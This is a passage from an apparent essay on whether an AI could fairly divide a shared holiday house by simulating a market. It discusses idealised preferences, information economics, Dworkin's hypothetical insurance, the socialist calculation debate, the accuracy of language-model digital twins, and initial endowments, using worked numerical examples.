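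Sobel replies that informed desires are "more genuinely for their object". If Ana wants a winter week because she imagines a warm house, she wants the week she has imagined, which isn't the one she would get. He compares the adviser to a careful ice cream tasting, in which the organisers clean people's palates and vary the order of the flavours. These precautions ensure that people react to the ice cream and not to a leftover taste such as toothpaste, and nobody needs to know beforehand which flavour a person ought to like best. Sobel also doubts that people find informed desires alien, since travellers ask local people where to eat.

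Enoch rejected this defence in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, and the debate has continued. Dorsey holds that subjectivism requires idealised attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose. Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, criticises a recent account based on idealised agents and defends a simpler form of subjectivism.

The dispute matters to a designer because any correction to Ana's wishes could depend on the AI's view of what is good for her, and a simulated market is attractive partly because it doesn't require such a view. Sobel's defence justifies only corrections that give her an accurate picture of what the weeks would be like. It does not justify making her more prudent, more sociable or less fond of noisy boats. It might justify the skating forecast, if the AI is right about how much she would enjoy skating,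 but it does not settle whether Ben should lose winter weeks before she has tried it.

### Too many ideal selves

Moorhouse and MacAskill, who hope for trade between moral outlooks, argue more generally that a single correct way to idealise a person would bind people whether or not they endorsed it. Subjectivists can hardly accept such a standard, since doubts about standards of that kind drew them to subjectivism. But if each person's own attitudes determine the procedure, it has what Moorhouse and MacAskill call free parameters, meaning settings that the facts do not fix. These include how to resolve conflicts among the person's own preferences, how much intuitions should count against simple principles, which arguments should count as persuasive, and how far the result may depart from what the person thinks now.

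Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reflection to walking. People who start together and walk ten metres will still be near one another, but over a hundred miles slight differences in direction will separate them widely. The comparison is about whether humanity will come to agree about morality, but the same settings also affect how a single person is idealised. Two AIs with identical data about Ana could idealise her differently and buy her different calendars without either making an error. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suspect that many people would find their idealised self undesirably alien.

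Horne explains why more information can leave a person with more ideal selves instead of fewer. At first it removes options, such as the glass of petrol. Then it adds some, because people would love many things if they tried them. Horne imagines "Greenie", who cares about health, friendship, interesting work and above all the environment. With full information she might be equally satisfied as a marine biologist, a climate scientist or an investor in green technology. She might also be satisfied as an eco-terrorist, and subjectivism has no independent moral rule to exclude that life.

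One could give authority to the ideal self that is closest to the actual person. Horne objects that nobody has a clear measure of closeness, which could depend on the number of desires preserved, their strength or how long the person has held them. It is also odd to idealise someone because their present desires are unreliable, and then use those desires to choose among the results. One could also let the ideal selves vote. Horne thinks one can solve the technical problems with voting, but doubts that the outcome would be connected closely enough to what moves the actual person.

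Horne answers that the actual person is free to choose which ideal self to trust. At the lake house, the AI would show Ana the skater's calendar and the sailor's calendar and ask which future appeals to her. This would respect her more than letting a hidden setting in the software decide. It would also make the procedure less of a simulation, because the real Ana would make the decisive choice.

### Preferences as a stand-in for values

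Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people construct preferences out of their values and reasons, and that a ranking of options leaves out most of those values and reasons. This concern applies even before anyone idealises the preferences. Suppose Ana wants the first week of August because her family has gathered at the lake that week ever since her grandmother died, and Ben wants it for the fishing. The simulated market records only how many other weeks each would give up for it.

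The missing reasons matter when circumstances change. If the family moves its gathering to October, Ana no longer prefers August, though she values her family as much as before. An AI with a record of why she wanted the week could infer the change, but one with only her ranking would use an outdated preference.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values may be incommensurable, meaning a person has no common scale for comparing them. Ana might be unable to name any number of ski weeks that would make up for missing the gathering. The utility functions used for the lake house rule this out because they give a rate of exchange at every bundle. If Ana has no such rate, the AI has invented one, and giving her more facts may not produce it.

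Their alternative is to align AI systems with normative standards that suit each system's social role and that the people affected have agreed on. An AI that divides holiday houses might be required to tell both owners about any defects and forbidden to base calendars on tastes they have not yet acquired. Such standards would settle the skating case without a theory of Ana's ideal self. But Ana and Ben would still have to agree on them, and an owner who expected to benefit from forecasts of new tastes would have reason to object.

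### News that destroys insurance

Information can do harm even if it changes nobody's tastes. Suppose Ana and Ben each own a boat worth 100, and a storm is about to do 60 of damage to one of the boats, with each equally likely to be hit. Both dislike risk, and each has a utility equal to the natural logarithm of their wealth.

Without insurance, each of them has an even chance of ending with 100 or 40. The expected utility is ½ ln 100 + ½ ln 40 = ln √4,000, or about ln 63.2, so the gamble is worth as much to each of them as a certain 63.2. But they could agree that whoever is lucky will pay the other 30. Both would then have 70 whatever happens, so the agreement is worth almost 7 to each of them. It costs nothing to provide, because the two boats will be worth 140 in total after the storm either way.

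Now suppose a perfect forecast arrives before they sign, and it shows the storm will hit Ana's boat. Ben knows he will keep his 100. Any payment that helps Ana would make him poorer, so he won't sell her cover at a price she would accept. Ana ends with 40 and Ben with 100. Before the forecast, each would have paid almost 7 to stop anyone from publishing it.

Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) assumed perfect markets in which trading costs nothing, so the loss does not come from the cost of trading, and an AI that simulated the market flawlessly would reproduce it. The outcome, 40 for Ana and 100 for Ben, is also consistent with the first welfare theorem. It is a competitive equilibrium in which no trade takes place, and it is Pareto efficient because nobody can help Ana without hurting Ben.

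The theorem does not require people to know the future, though Autor's condition that they have full information may seem to require the forecast. The theorem also holds for markets in which people trade promises that depend on uncertain events, as long as they all have the same information. Ana and Ben have the same information when neither knows where the storm will strike.

The owners would value the forecast more if they could act on it. Suppose the owner of the threatened boat could tow it to shelter and reduce the damage, so that it is worth *v* after the storm. A forecast without insurance is then worth √(100*v*) to each owner in advance. Insurance without a forecast is worth 70, so the forecast is better if *v* is above 49, which means that towing cuts the damage from 60 to less than 51.

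Gaballo and Ordoñez (2021), in *The Two Faces of Information*, study both effects in a single model. Public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but also prevents them from sharing risk through the market. They work out when sharing risk is better, and in those cases even free and precise public information makes society worse off. They also find that people without information still share too little risk, because they ignore how their own trades benefit everyone else.

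An AI that controls the timing could get both benefits by committing Ana and Ben to share the loss before it releases the forecast. If towing the boat limits the damage to 50 and the agreement obliges the owner to tow it, they would have 150 between them, or 75 each. But this only works if the AI can get their agreement before anyone knows who will need help.

### Why prices cannot reveal everything

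Ana and Ben got the forecast for free, but somebody usually has to gather information. In a real market, people do this partly because they can profit from knowing something others don't. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed that this creates a problem for any market in which prices reveal everything.

In the model of Grossman and Stiglitz (1976), a fraction *λ* of traders know a fact *η* about the return on an asset. Their demand, *X_I*(*P*, *η*), depends on both the price *P* and the fact. The demand of the uninformed traders, *X_U*(*P*), depends on the price alone. If the supply per trader is *X*, the market clears when

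*λX_I*(*P*, *η*) + (1 − *λ*)*X_U*(*P*) = *X*.

Good news makes the informed traders want more of the asset, so the price has to rise. Anyone who understands the market can then infer the news from the price.

Suppose a share will pay either 80 or 120, with equal odds, and it costs 5 to find out which. If the price fully reveals the answer, the people who paid 5 know no more than those who just looked at the price, so nobody will pay. But if nobody investigates, the price can't reveal anything. The share then sells for around 100, assuming traders do not mind the risk, so someone would pay 5 to investigate because they could make 20 by trading it, and the reasoning starts again. There is no stable outcome in which information is costly and prices reveal all of it. In practice, random changes in supply and demand can hide part of what the informed traders know, which lets them earn enough to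 cover their costs.

Stiglitz later argued in *The Revolution of Information Economics* that such work had overturned the presumption that markets are efficient and shown that the standard competitive model is fragile. The paradox implies that, if information is costly, no real market could reach the state of a simulated market in which everyone knows everything, however long it ran.

An AI can still compute the result because simulated traders don't need to be paid for their research, though real people might. Suppose Ana spends a weekend finding out that roadworks will cut the house off for much of the winter. In a real market, she could buy summer weeks before Ben hears the news. If the AI gives her discovery to the simulated Ben, the real Ben benefits without having done the work, and Ana has less reason to investigate next year. That may be fine for a fact the AI could have found by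 itself. For other facts, the designer has to decide whether the discoverer may profit.

### Insurance bought behind partial ignorance

Nobody can buy insurance before birth against being born with a disability. Ronald Dworkin, whose auction inspired the equal-currency design, proposed asking what insurance people would have bought if they had not known who would be affected. He wanted to compensate people for brute luck, which does not come from a risk they chose to take, as opposed to option luck, which results from a gamble they chose.

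In the procedure described in lecture notes from Pomona College, the government works out the average policy that people would have bought in ignorance, charges everyone the premium through the tax system, and pays the benefit to those who have the condition. Applying this to the two boats undoes the effect of the forecast. With even odds, Ana and Ben would each have paid 30 for a policy that pays out 60. The AI takes 30 from each of them and pays Ana 60, so each ends with 70, even though everyone now knows whose boat the storm will hit.

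In Dworkin's thought experiment, people are only partly ignorant. *Dworkin, death-panels, drug research etc* (2009), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, describes his version for health care. Society treats its members with equal concern, and everybody knows the costs, risks and likely results of every medical procedure, but nobody knows anyone's chances of getting a particular illness. Dworkin holds that a just society would provide whatever care people would buy in a free market under these conditions. People know enough to refuse a very expensive treatment that rarely works, but not enough to refuse to share the cost of an illness they will never have.

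Pomona College's *Dworkin on equality* raises the objection that a policy nobody bought cannot turn brute luck into option luck, since the person never had any options to exercise. Every simulated trade raises the question of whether hypothetical agreements can bind anyone, which also bears on the AI's authority. The payment may also be too small. The Pomona notes observe that a person with a disability could receive a generous payout and still envy the resources of people without disabilities, in which case the result fails Dworkin's own envy test.

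The economist John Roemer found a more surprising problem: the insurance can leave disabled people worse off than an equal division would. Suppose two people have 200 to share, and one of them will have a disability that doubles the cost of any given standard of living. The disabled person gets as much out of 100 as the other gets out of 50. Neither knows who it will be. Each has a utility equal to the square root of the standard of living, and they choose *a* for the able-bodied person and *d* for the disabled person to maximise

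½√*a* + ½√(*d*/2), where *a* + *d* = 200.

The best choice is to make *a* twice *d*, since moving a unit from either person to the other would then bring no gain. The able-bodied person gets about 133 and the disabled person about 67. An equal division would have given the disabled person 100, so the policy reduces that person's utility from about 7.1 to 5.8. Average utility rises slightly, from 8.54 to 8.66, because the able-bodied person gets more out of each unit. People who care only about their average prospects will send resources where they produce the most utility.

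The disabled person's share depends heavily on how cautious the buyers are. If their utility is the logarithm of the standard of living, they choose an equal division and the disabled person gets no compensation. If it is minus one divided by the standard of living, which means they dislike risk more, the disabled person gets about 117. That is still less than the 133 needed to give both people the same standard of living.

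Dworkin's defenders can reply that he was asking about ordinary insurance, and no ordinary policy charges people for becoming disabled and pays them for staying healthy. If such contracts are excluded, the buyers in the square-root example would take out no cover and each person would keep 100. That prevents the perverse transfer, but the disabled person gets no compensation. His defenders can also reply that Dworkin wanted to equalise resources, not welfare, and did not picture buyers as calculating their expected utility. He relied on the cover that an average person would think prudent. This avoids Roemer's calculation, but the result then depends on a judgement about prudence, which is much harder for an AI to compute.

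Fleurbaey (2006), in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, argues that people should never be held responsible for luck, good or bad, even when they chose to gamble. He examines two other standards. Under egalitarian equivalence, everyone should be as well off, by their own preferences, as they would be with equal resources and the same reference circumstances. Conditional equality compares people's situations by one common set of preferences. In the example above, with an able-bodied person's circumstances as the reference, both standards give the disabled person 133 and the other person 67. Fleurbaey finds that these standards sometimes support policies similar to those based on option luck, but neither makes compensation depend on how much risk people would have taken.

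### Choosing what the parties may know

Ana and Ben might also have partial information, somewhere between complete ignorance and a perfect forecast. Suppose Ana's mooring is more exposed than Ben's, so that the storm will hit her boat with a probability of 0.9. Their boats will be worth 140 in total either way, so they would still insure each other fully, but on worse terms for Ana. In equilibrium, she ends with the expected value of her boat, 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 100 = 46, and Ben ends with the expected value of his, 94.

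| What the simulated parties know | Ana ends with | Ben ends with |
|---|---|---|
| The storm is equally likely to hit either boat | 70 | 70 |
| It will hit Ana's boat with a probability of 0.9 | 46 | 94 |
| It will certainly hit Ana's boat | 40 | 100 |

All three results are Pareto-efficient competitive equilibria. The boats, the storm and the owners' attitudes to risk are the same in each, but changing what the AI lets the simulated parties know moves 30 from one owner to the other. No theorem about markets can determine which row is right, because the rows differ only in who bears the loss.

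People would probably want to know how Ana came to have the exposed mooring. If the harbour assigned moorings by lottery, it seems fair to ignore the difference and use the first row. If she chose the exposed one because it was cheaper, Ben can reasonably ask for the second row. A designer could also forbid the AI to use the storm forecast when it divides the loss, but require it to tell Ana about the broken heating before she spends her tokens on January. She would like to know both facts, but the designer would be treating them differently because of a view about which losses people ought to share.

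## Learning what people want without real trade

In the lake-house example so far, the AI already knows Ana's and Ben's utility functions. A real AI would have to find out that Ana spends three quarters of her budget on summer. In a real market nobody has to find this out, because Ana buys what she wants and her purchases help to set the price. Economists have argued for a century about whether anyone could get the same information without letting people trade.

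### The socialist calculation debate

*The Socialist Calculation Debate*, by Boettke, Candela and Truitt, dates the argument to 1920, when Mises attacked public ownership of the means of production. His objection concerned capital goods, the machines and materials that firms use to make other things. If the state owns every sawmill and boatyard, nobody buys or sells planks, so planks have no price. A planner can count them but can't tell whether ten planks do more good in a boat or in tables, or whether saving a few is worth an extra hour of labour.

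Lange proposed that a planning board find such prices without real exchange, either by trial and error or by solving the equations that set demand equal to supply. McAllester's shadow price of $11 for a plank is an example.

Hayek's 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" asked where the board would get the equations. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, divides the argument into five conditions. The relevant knowledge is spread over many people. Much of it concerns particular times and places, and much is tacit, so people use it without being able to state it. Ana may know which August evenings are worth staying for but be unable to write down a rule. Circumstances also change, so a report may be out of date when it reaches the centre. Prices get around these problems by condensing what people know into a number. When planks become expensive, a boatyard can use fewer of them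 without knowing why the price rose. Finally, prices do this only where there is competition and people have property rights.

In 1968 Hayek made the stronger claim that competition creates some of the knowledge it uses. On this view, there may be no fact about how many winter weeks Ana would give up for the first week of August until she faces a price and decides.

An AI that replaces a market has to collect data and compute an answer from it, and some of the data may not exist until people choose. Better AI removes most of the difficulty of computing and some of the difficulty of collecting, but it helps much less with knowledge that people create by choosing.

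### Computing the answer

In 1962 the computer scientist Victor Glushkov proposed a national network to run the Soviet economy. According to *AI won't fix central planning*, a Cosmos Institute essay in defence of markets, the network would have cost the equivalent of more than a trillion dollars today, and the authorities balked. The arithmetic now takes little computing time. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) ran ninety rounds of calculation on a network of 2,600 interdependent industries in less than a hundredth of a second. That network was sparse and its equations were linear, and equilibrium prices can be much harder to find when people's preferences are less regular. Still, Fernández Salguero expects data, incentives and conflicting goals to cause a planner more trouble than the size of the calculation.

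One group of economists and mathematicians thinks there is also a limit in principle. Komendarczyk, Block and colleagues (2026), in *A Formalization of Austrian Economics*, translate Mises's theory of purposeful action into formal logic. They derive results such as diminishing marginal utility from explicit axioms, and use the proof checker Lean to show that the axioms are consistent. They also announce a result about planning but leave the proof to later work. They expect to show that it is undecidable whether an economy has any feasible allocation that meets a given target, which means that no single procedure can answer this question correctly for every possible economy.

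The sketched argument builds a separate economy for each computer program and input. If the target in each economy can be reached only when the matching program eventually stops, a procedure that worked for every economy could also determine whether any given program will stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs and inputs.

Even if this result were fully proved, a planner could still divide the weeks between Ana and Ben. The result rules out a single method that works for all economies, but particular economies can still be easy to solve. There are only 169 ways to divide 12 summer weeks and 12 winter weeks between two people in whole weeks, and an AI could check them all. Komendarczyk and colleagues point out that the result would not rule out an all-knowing planner either. It limits algorithms that run on physical devices, and a being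 that already knew every valuation and the whole future would not need an algorithm. The limit would still apply to Parson's Max, because a computer with unlimited speed and memory still runs algorithms. It would also apply to markets, unless traders can do something that no algorithm can.

### Collecting what people know

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case because it turns local knowledge into data that can travel. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés. Each manager puts effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes. An extra bit of that effort is worth *λ* times as much when headquarters coordinates both cafés, and a manager working without headquarters could produce a fraction *α* of its uncoordinated value. If everything the managers know can be transferred, central ownership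 is sure to produce more when

*λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

With *α* at 0.2, coordination has to make effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. But if the knowledge stays in the managers' heads, headquarters can't use what one manager knows when it deals with the other café, so the gain from coordination disappears and the managers should own the cafés. This is Hayek's case, and AI undermines it by making the knowledge transferable.

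A version with more cafés covers the limits of computing. If there are *N* cafés and headquarters can keep track of only *K* of them, the condition becomes

*λ* > (*N*/*K*)(1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

For ten cafés with *α* at 0.2, raising *K* from five to ten lowers the threshold from about 2.49 to 1.24.

In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell its shops when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that a distant office can now learn more from Walmart's sales data about a customer's loyalty to peppermint ice cream than a local shopkeeper once knew. They concede that highly idiosyncratic preferences are harder to predict and that machines may never learn preferences perfectly, but they expect the gap to shrink.

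But Walmart's customers paid for their ice cream. In *Liberalism Forever*, an August 2026 defence of markets and democracy, Goldstein and Salib distinguish two functions of prices. Markets elicit information by giving people choices that reveal what they want, and aggregate it by combining everyone's choices into prices. Computers have become very good at aggregating, but Goldstein and Salib doubt that AI can replace the eliciting, since people can't report what they know only tacitly. Walmart's system fits their account because it centrally aggregates what customers revealed by shopping.

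Some of the newest methods for simulating people also depend on trade. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals*, trained a language model to forecast prices in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The model had to infer which groups of traders would react to a piece of news, and how. It was then competitive at predicting how individuals would respond in four other tests, although it had not trained on data about individuals. Its training data came from traders with money at stake. If simulations replaced many markets, they would remove a source of data that they need.

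The Cosmos Institute objects that some knowledge can't be collected. Its example is a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks to extend a loan. A model could learn from recordings of such meetings, but somebody has to decide what to record, which already requires the judgement the model is supposed to learn. The Institute admits that driving once looked like this kind of skill, and that cars now drive themselves. It is therefore risky to conclude that a machine can't learn something because people can't explain it. The bank manager's knowledge is also about other people, whereas the lake-house AI needs to know about Ana, who can answer its questions.

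### A planner tested against two markets

Fernández Salguero's main experiment, published in June 2026, compared planning with markets in a computer simulation. Each world had 150 industries in ten regions, 140 firms and seven groups of people with different needs. A planner estimated demand, calculated what every industry had to produce and gave priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms responded to profits over ten rounds while prices rose and fell with demand. A "meta-market" added smoother prices and larger reserves. A separate program scored each system on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet needs, inequality, pollution and administrative cost, and combined the scores using 25 sets of weights.

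| Average loss (lower is better) | Planner | Ordinary market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten initial worlds | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Five further worlds | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |

The planner beat the meta-market in all fifteen worlds under every set of weights, and beat both markets in a hundred more worlds. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left about 8% of essential demand unmet, compared with 78% in the ordinary market.

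Fernández Salguero warns that the design favours the planner. The program assigned firms to industries at random, so in a typical world 61 of the 150 industries had no firm. New firms could not enter. The planner knew how much each industry needed from the others, but the firms made no use of this information. The program also set the planner's rights violations to zero, so no test could have found any. Running more worlds does not help, since each has the same flaws.

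The experiment also avoids most of the problem of collecting data. The program gives the planner a slightly noisy version of true demand, so its estimates are off by only about 3.3% on average. Hayek asked how a planner would get estimates nearly that accurate. The result shows that a planner who already has good data can beat a market with missing firms, which few of Hayek's followers would deny.

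### Knowledge that people create by choosing

In *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, Boettke and Candela (2023) argue that computing power cannot replace the process of discovery that competition sets off. Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, argue that this is the wrong conclusion to draw from Boettke and Candela's own account of markets. They hold that advances in technology do affect whether planning is feasible and have already changed the debate.

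One example in the Cosmos essay comes from the economist Israel Kirzner. A mother pays five dollars for a toy that calms her teething child, then sees that it is only marbles in a clear container, which she could have put together at home for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but had not been alert to the opportunity. The example is weak evidence against AI, because a system that searched possible uses of household objects might well have thought of the toy.

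The Sony Walkman is a better example. Akio Morita launched it in 1979 although Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. According to the essay, the desire for a Walkman was partly a result of the Walkman's existence, so no survey could have found it. Morita did have some evidence, because he had noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach. An AI might notice this and make the same guess. But neither could know the guess was right until people had a chance to buy the product, and even a trial sale is a real trade. The argument therefore allows for AI entrepreneurs, but it counts against an AI that decides what people want without offering it for sale.

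Goldstein and Salib add that a planner who overcame all these problems would still have little to offer, because a market without failures is already efficient by the first welfare theorem. This argument is weaker for the lake house, since two people haggling over one calendar are not a competitive market. More generally, people would turn to a simulation mainly where no good market exists.

There is also less to discover in dividing the lake house than in the market for music players, because the goods are a fixed list of 24 weeks. But people who bargain sometimes change the list. Ben might offer to sleep in the boathouse so that they can both come in July. A simulation that only divides weeks would never find this arrangement. An AI could suggest it, but Ana and Ben may not know whether they like sharing until they have tried it for a week.

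### How well language models predict individuals

Whether an AI could learn enough about Ana to trade for her is partly an empirical question. Researchers have begun to test it with digital twins, which are language models that receive a lot of information about one real person and predict that person's answers.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The participants also filled in surveys and played five games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with another person. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again, which shows how consistent their own answers were. The study has since been updated with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5. The table shows the share of survey answers that each method matched exactly, and its average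 error in the games on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Basis of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in the games |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.39 |
| The most common answer, or the average choice in the games | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Model with demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Model with interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

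On survey questions, the interview and surveys together closed about two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing from demographics and the consistency of people's own answers. The same information did not improve predictions of what people did with money in the games, where the model did no better than a guess that everyone would make the average choice. It overpredicted how much people would maximise their earnings. A simulated market depends on predicting what people would choose when something is at stake, so the games are the more relevant test. They also support Goldstein and Salib's point about eliciting preferences, since two hours of talk helped to predict people's survey answers but not their choices in the games.

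An earlier test was more discouraging. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions and ran 19 new studies with 1,784 participants. They scored each twin on how close its answers were to its human's, so an answer one point off on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. Twins given only demographic facts scored 0.746, the same model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The correlation between twins and their humans was about 0.20, so the twins were poor at predicting which people would give higher answers than others. Most of these results came from the older model GPT-4.1, but none of the alternatives the team tested, including Gemini 3 Pro, did better overall.

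More recent twins distinguish people better. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) used a long-running German household survey to build twins of 500 people, then tested the twins on 183 held-back questions. Their best twins scored 78.8% for closeness, and the highest correlation was 0.59. Part of the difference may be that these questions came from the same survey as the data used to build the twins, whereas Peng and colleagues ran entirely new studies.

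The errors are systematic. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' answers varied less than the humans' in 154 of 164 comparisons. The twins also relied on demographic stereotypes, gave more rational and more socially approved answers, and were more accurate for people with higher incomes and more education. By adding interviews and surveys, Park and colleagues roughly halved most of the distortions they measured and narrowed the accuracy gaps by income and education, but they did not reduce the excess rationality.

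Evidence about willingness to pay is thinner. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite work by Brand and colleagues in which standard GPT models often estimated people's willingness to pay badly, sometimes even getting the sign wrong. Training the models on human choices for the same type of product improved the estimates. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports how language models vote on a tax to benefit a watershed. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 first-round trials, even at $3,000 a year for five years on an income of $75,000. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra voted yes less often as the tax rose, and almost never at $3,000. Their answers make economic sense but may still differ from Ana's.

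Models do much better with groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop and predicts how groups of people answer surveys. When the system was tested on new questions from survey families it had trained on, about 4.5% of respondents would have had to change their answers for the real results to match its predictions.

### What the errors would do to the calendar

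At the lake house, the AI only needs to know what share of their tokens each person would spend on summer. The true shares are 0.75 for Ana and 0.25 for Ben. The twins in Peng and colleagues' study were off by about 0.25 of the scale on average. That error was measured on a survey scale, so applying it to budget shares only illustrates what an error of that size could do.

Suppose the AI underestimates how much people differ, as the twins did, and predicts 0.5 for both Ana and Ben. It then gives each of them six weeks of each season, which is the even split they could have had without the simulation. The table also shows what happens when the AI is right about Ben and wrong only about Ana. The utilities are calculated from their true preferences.

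| Predicted summer share, Ana / Ben | Ana's summer and winter weeks | Ben's summer and winter weeks | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 / 0.25 (correct) | 9 and 3 | 3 and 9 | 6.84 | 6.84 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 6 and 6 | 6 and 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.5 / 0.25 | 8 and 4.8 | 4 and 7.2 | 7.04 | 6.22 |
| 0.95 / 0.25 | 9.5 and 0.75 | 2.5 and 11.25 | 5.04 | 7.72 |

The third row is the calendar from the skating example, except that here the AI is simply wrong about Ana's tastes. The mistake leaves Ben worse off and Ana slightly better off. The calendar is also no longer efficient, because Ana would give up 1.8 winter weeks for another summer week, and Ben would give one up for 0.6. In the last row, the error is only 0.2, about as much as people's own choices in the games changed within two weeks, but Ana does worse than under the even split.

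The correlations can also be used to estimate how often an AI would match tastes to the right person. Suppose the AI knows that one owner has Ana's tastes and the other has Ben's, but has to predict which is which. If it gets them the wrong way round, each receives the other's calendar and has a utility of only 3.95. It has to be right more than 71% of the time to do better on average than the even split. If tastes follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 puts two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, and a correlation of 0.59 about 70% of the time. The interviews and surveys that Park and colleagues used gave a correlation of 0.64 on questions with ordered answers, which corresponds to about 72%, barely above the 71% needed.

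An AI that accounted for how often it guesses wrong would stay closer to the even split. If it is right 70% of the time, its best allocation gives 7.5 summer weeks and 4.5 winter weeks to the person it thinks prefers summer, and the reverse to the other. The average utility is then about 6.15, less than a fifth of the way from the even split to the true market result. Asking Ana and Ben which season they prefer would raise it far more, if they answer honestly.

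Prediction is more useful when there are many people and they can still choose. Suppose a thousand people share 500 such houses, and half of them have Ana's tastes and half have Ben's. An AI that predicts a summer share of 0.5 for everyone still predicts total demand correctly despite being wrong about each person, so it correctly prices summer and winter weeks at one token each. If it imposes its computed calendars, everyone gets six weeks of each season. If it announces the prices and lets people buy, those with Ana's tastes get 9 summer weeks and 3 winter weeks, and the others get the reverse.

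Real choices would also expose a bias in the AI's predictions that affects the whole group. If the AI predicted an average summer share of 0.4, it would charge 0.8 tokens for a summer week and 1.2 for a winter week. At those prices, each pair of owners would try to buy 15 summer weeks when their house has only 12, and would leave two winter weeks unsold. The AI could see the shortage and raise the price of summer. If it imposed the calendars without letting anyone buy, its figures would balance and it would have no sign of the mistake.

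## Starting shares: who owns what before trade begins

To draw up a calendar, the AI has to know how many tokens Ana and Ben may each spend, which it couldn't work out even from a perfect forecast of their tastes. So far each has had 12. Suppose instead that Ana has 18 and Ben has 6.

Ana now spends 13.5 tokens on summer and 4.5 on winter, while Ben spends 1.5 and 4.5. Together they spend 15 tokens on the 12 summer weeks and 9 on the 12 winter weeks, so a summer week costs 1.25 tokens and a winter week costs 0.75. Ana gets 10.8 summer weeks and 6 winter weeks, and Ben gets 1.2 and 6. They had the same calendar when they also shared a car, but Ben got the car most of the time in return, whereas here he gets nothing.

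This calendar is as efficient as the one with equal budgets. Ana and Ben would each give up about 1.67 winter weeks for one more summer week, so no swap would help both. Ana's utility rises from 6.84 to 9.32, while Ben's falls from 6.84 to 4.01, well below the 6 he would get from an even split. Pareto efficiency doesn't rank the two calendars, because switching from either to the other makes one person worse off.

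### The envy test

Dworkin's envy test, which checks whether anyone would rather have another person's bundle, can distinguish the calendars. An *Editors' Note* in the journal that published the economist Hal Varian's assessment of Dworkin credits the idea to Varian and Duncan Foley. The table applies the test to Ben, since Ana never envies him in these cases.

| Tokens, Ana / Ben | Ana's summer and winter weeks | Ben's summer and winter weeks | Ben's utility from his own weeks | Ben's utility from Ana's weeks |
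|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 12 | 9 and 3 | 3 and 9 | 6.84 | 3.95 |
| 14.4 / 9.6 | 9.8 and 4 | 2.2 and 8 | 5.78 | 5.01 |
| 18 / 6 | 10.8 and 6 | 1.2 and 6 | 4.01 | 6.95 |

With equal budgets, everyone always passes the test. If Ben had preferred Ana's weeks, he could have bought them, since they cost 12 tokens and he had 12. In the last row, he would much rather have her weeks, but they cost 18 tokens and he has only 6.

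In the middle row, Ana has 1.5 times as many tokens as Ben, yet he still prefers his own weeks because hers contain too little winter. With these tastes, he would envy her only if her budget were more than about 1.73 times his. Passing the envy test therefore doesn't show that the starting shares were equal.

### Why the Coase theorem does not help

The Coase theorem predicts that if transaction costs are low, the parties will reach an efficient deal whoever holds the rights at the start. But there may be several efficient deals, and which one they reach can depend on who held the initial rights.

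Suppose Ana wants to run a loud speedboat in August. This is worth $500 to her whether or not she already has the right to do it, because she is rich enough that $500 doesn't matter to her. Ben has little money and could pay at most $200 for quiet, but if he already had a right to quiet, he wouldn't sell it for less than $1,000. The boat runs if Ana starts with the right, because Ben can't afford to buy her out, and August is quiet if Ben starts with it, because Ana won't pay his price. Both outcomes are efficient, and in each the right stays with the person who was assigned it before trade began.

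Krier gives a similar example, in which a poor farmer sells pollution rights cheaply to a rich factory because the farmer needs cash now. He concludes that the initial allocation of rights is "a constitutional choice, not a technicality". Who holds the rights at the start affects what people can afford to bid, and so which efficient outcome the market reaches.

Goldstein and Salib worry less about starting shares. They argue that trade moves resources to their highest-value users, whoever had them first, and point out that neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its world market today, despite enormous early advantages. Like Coase's claim about the farmer and the cattle-raiser, this is a good argument about businesses. It works less well for the speedboat, because nobody can say whether Ana or Ben is the highest-value user of a quiet August until the right is assigned. The fall of Standard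 Oil also doesn't show that people who began with nothing caught up with its owners' heirs. Goldstein and Salib accept that more wealth doesn't always mean more welfare, and they would use taxes and transfers to correct this, but whoever sets the transfers still needs a view about who should have what.

### Buying prices and selling prices

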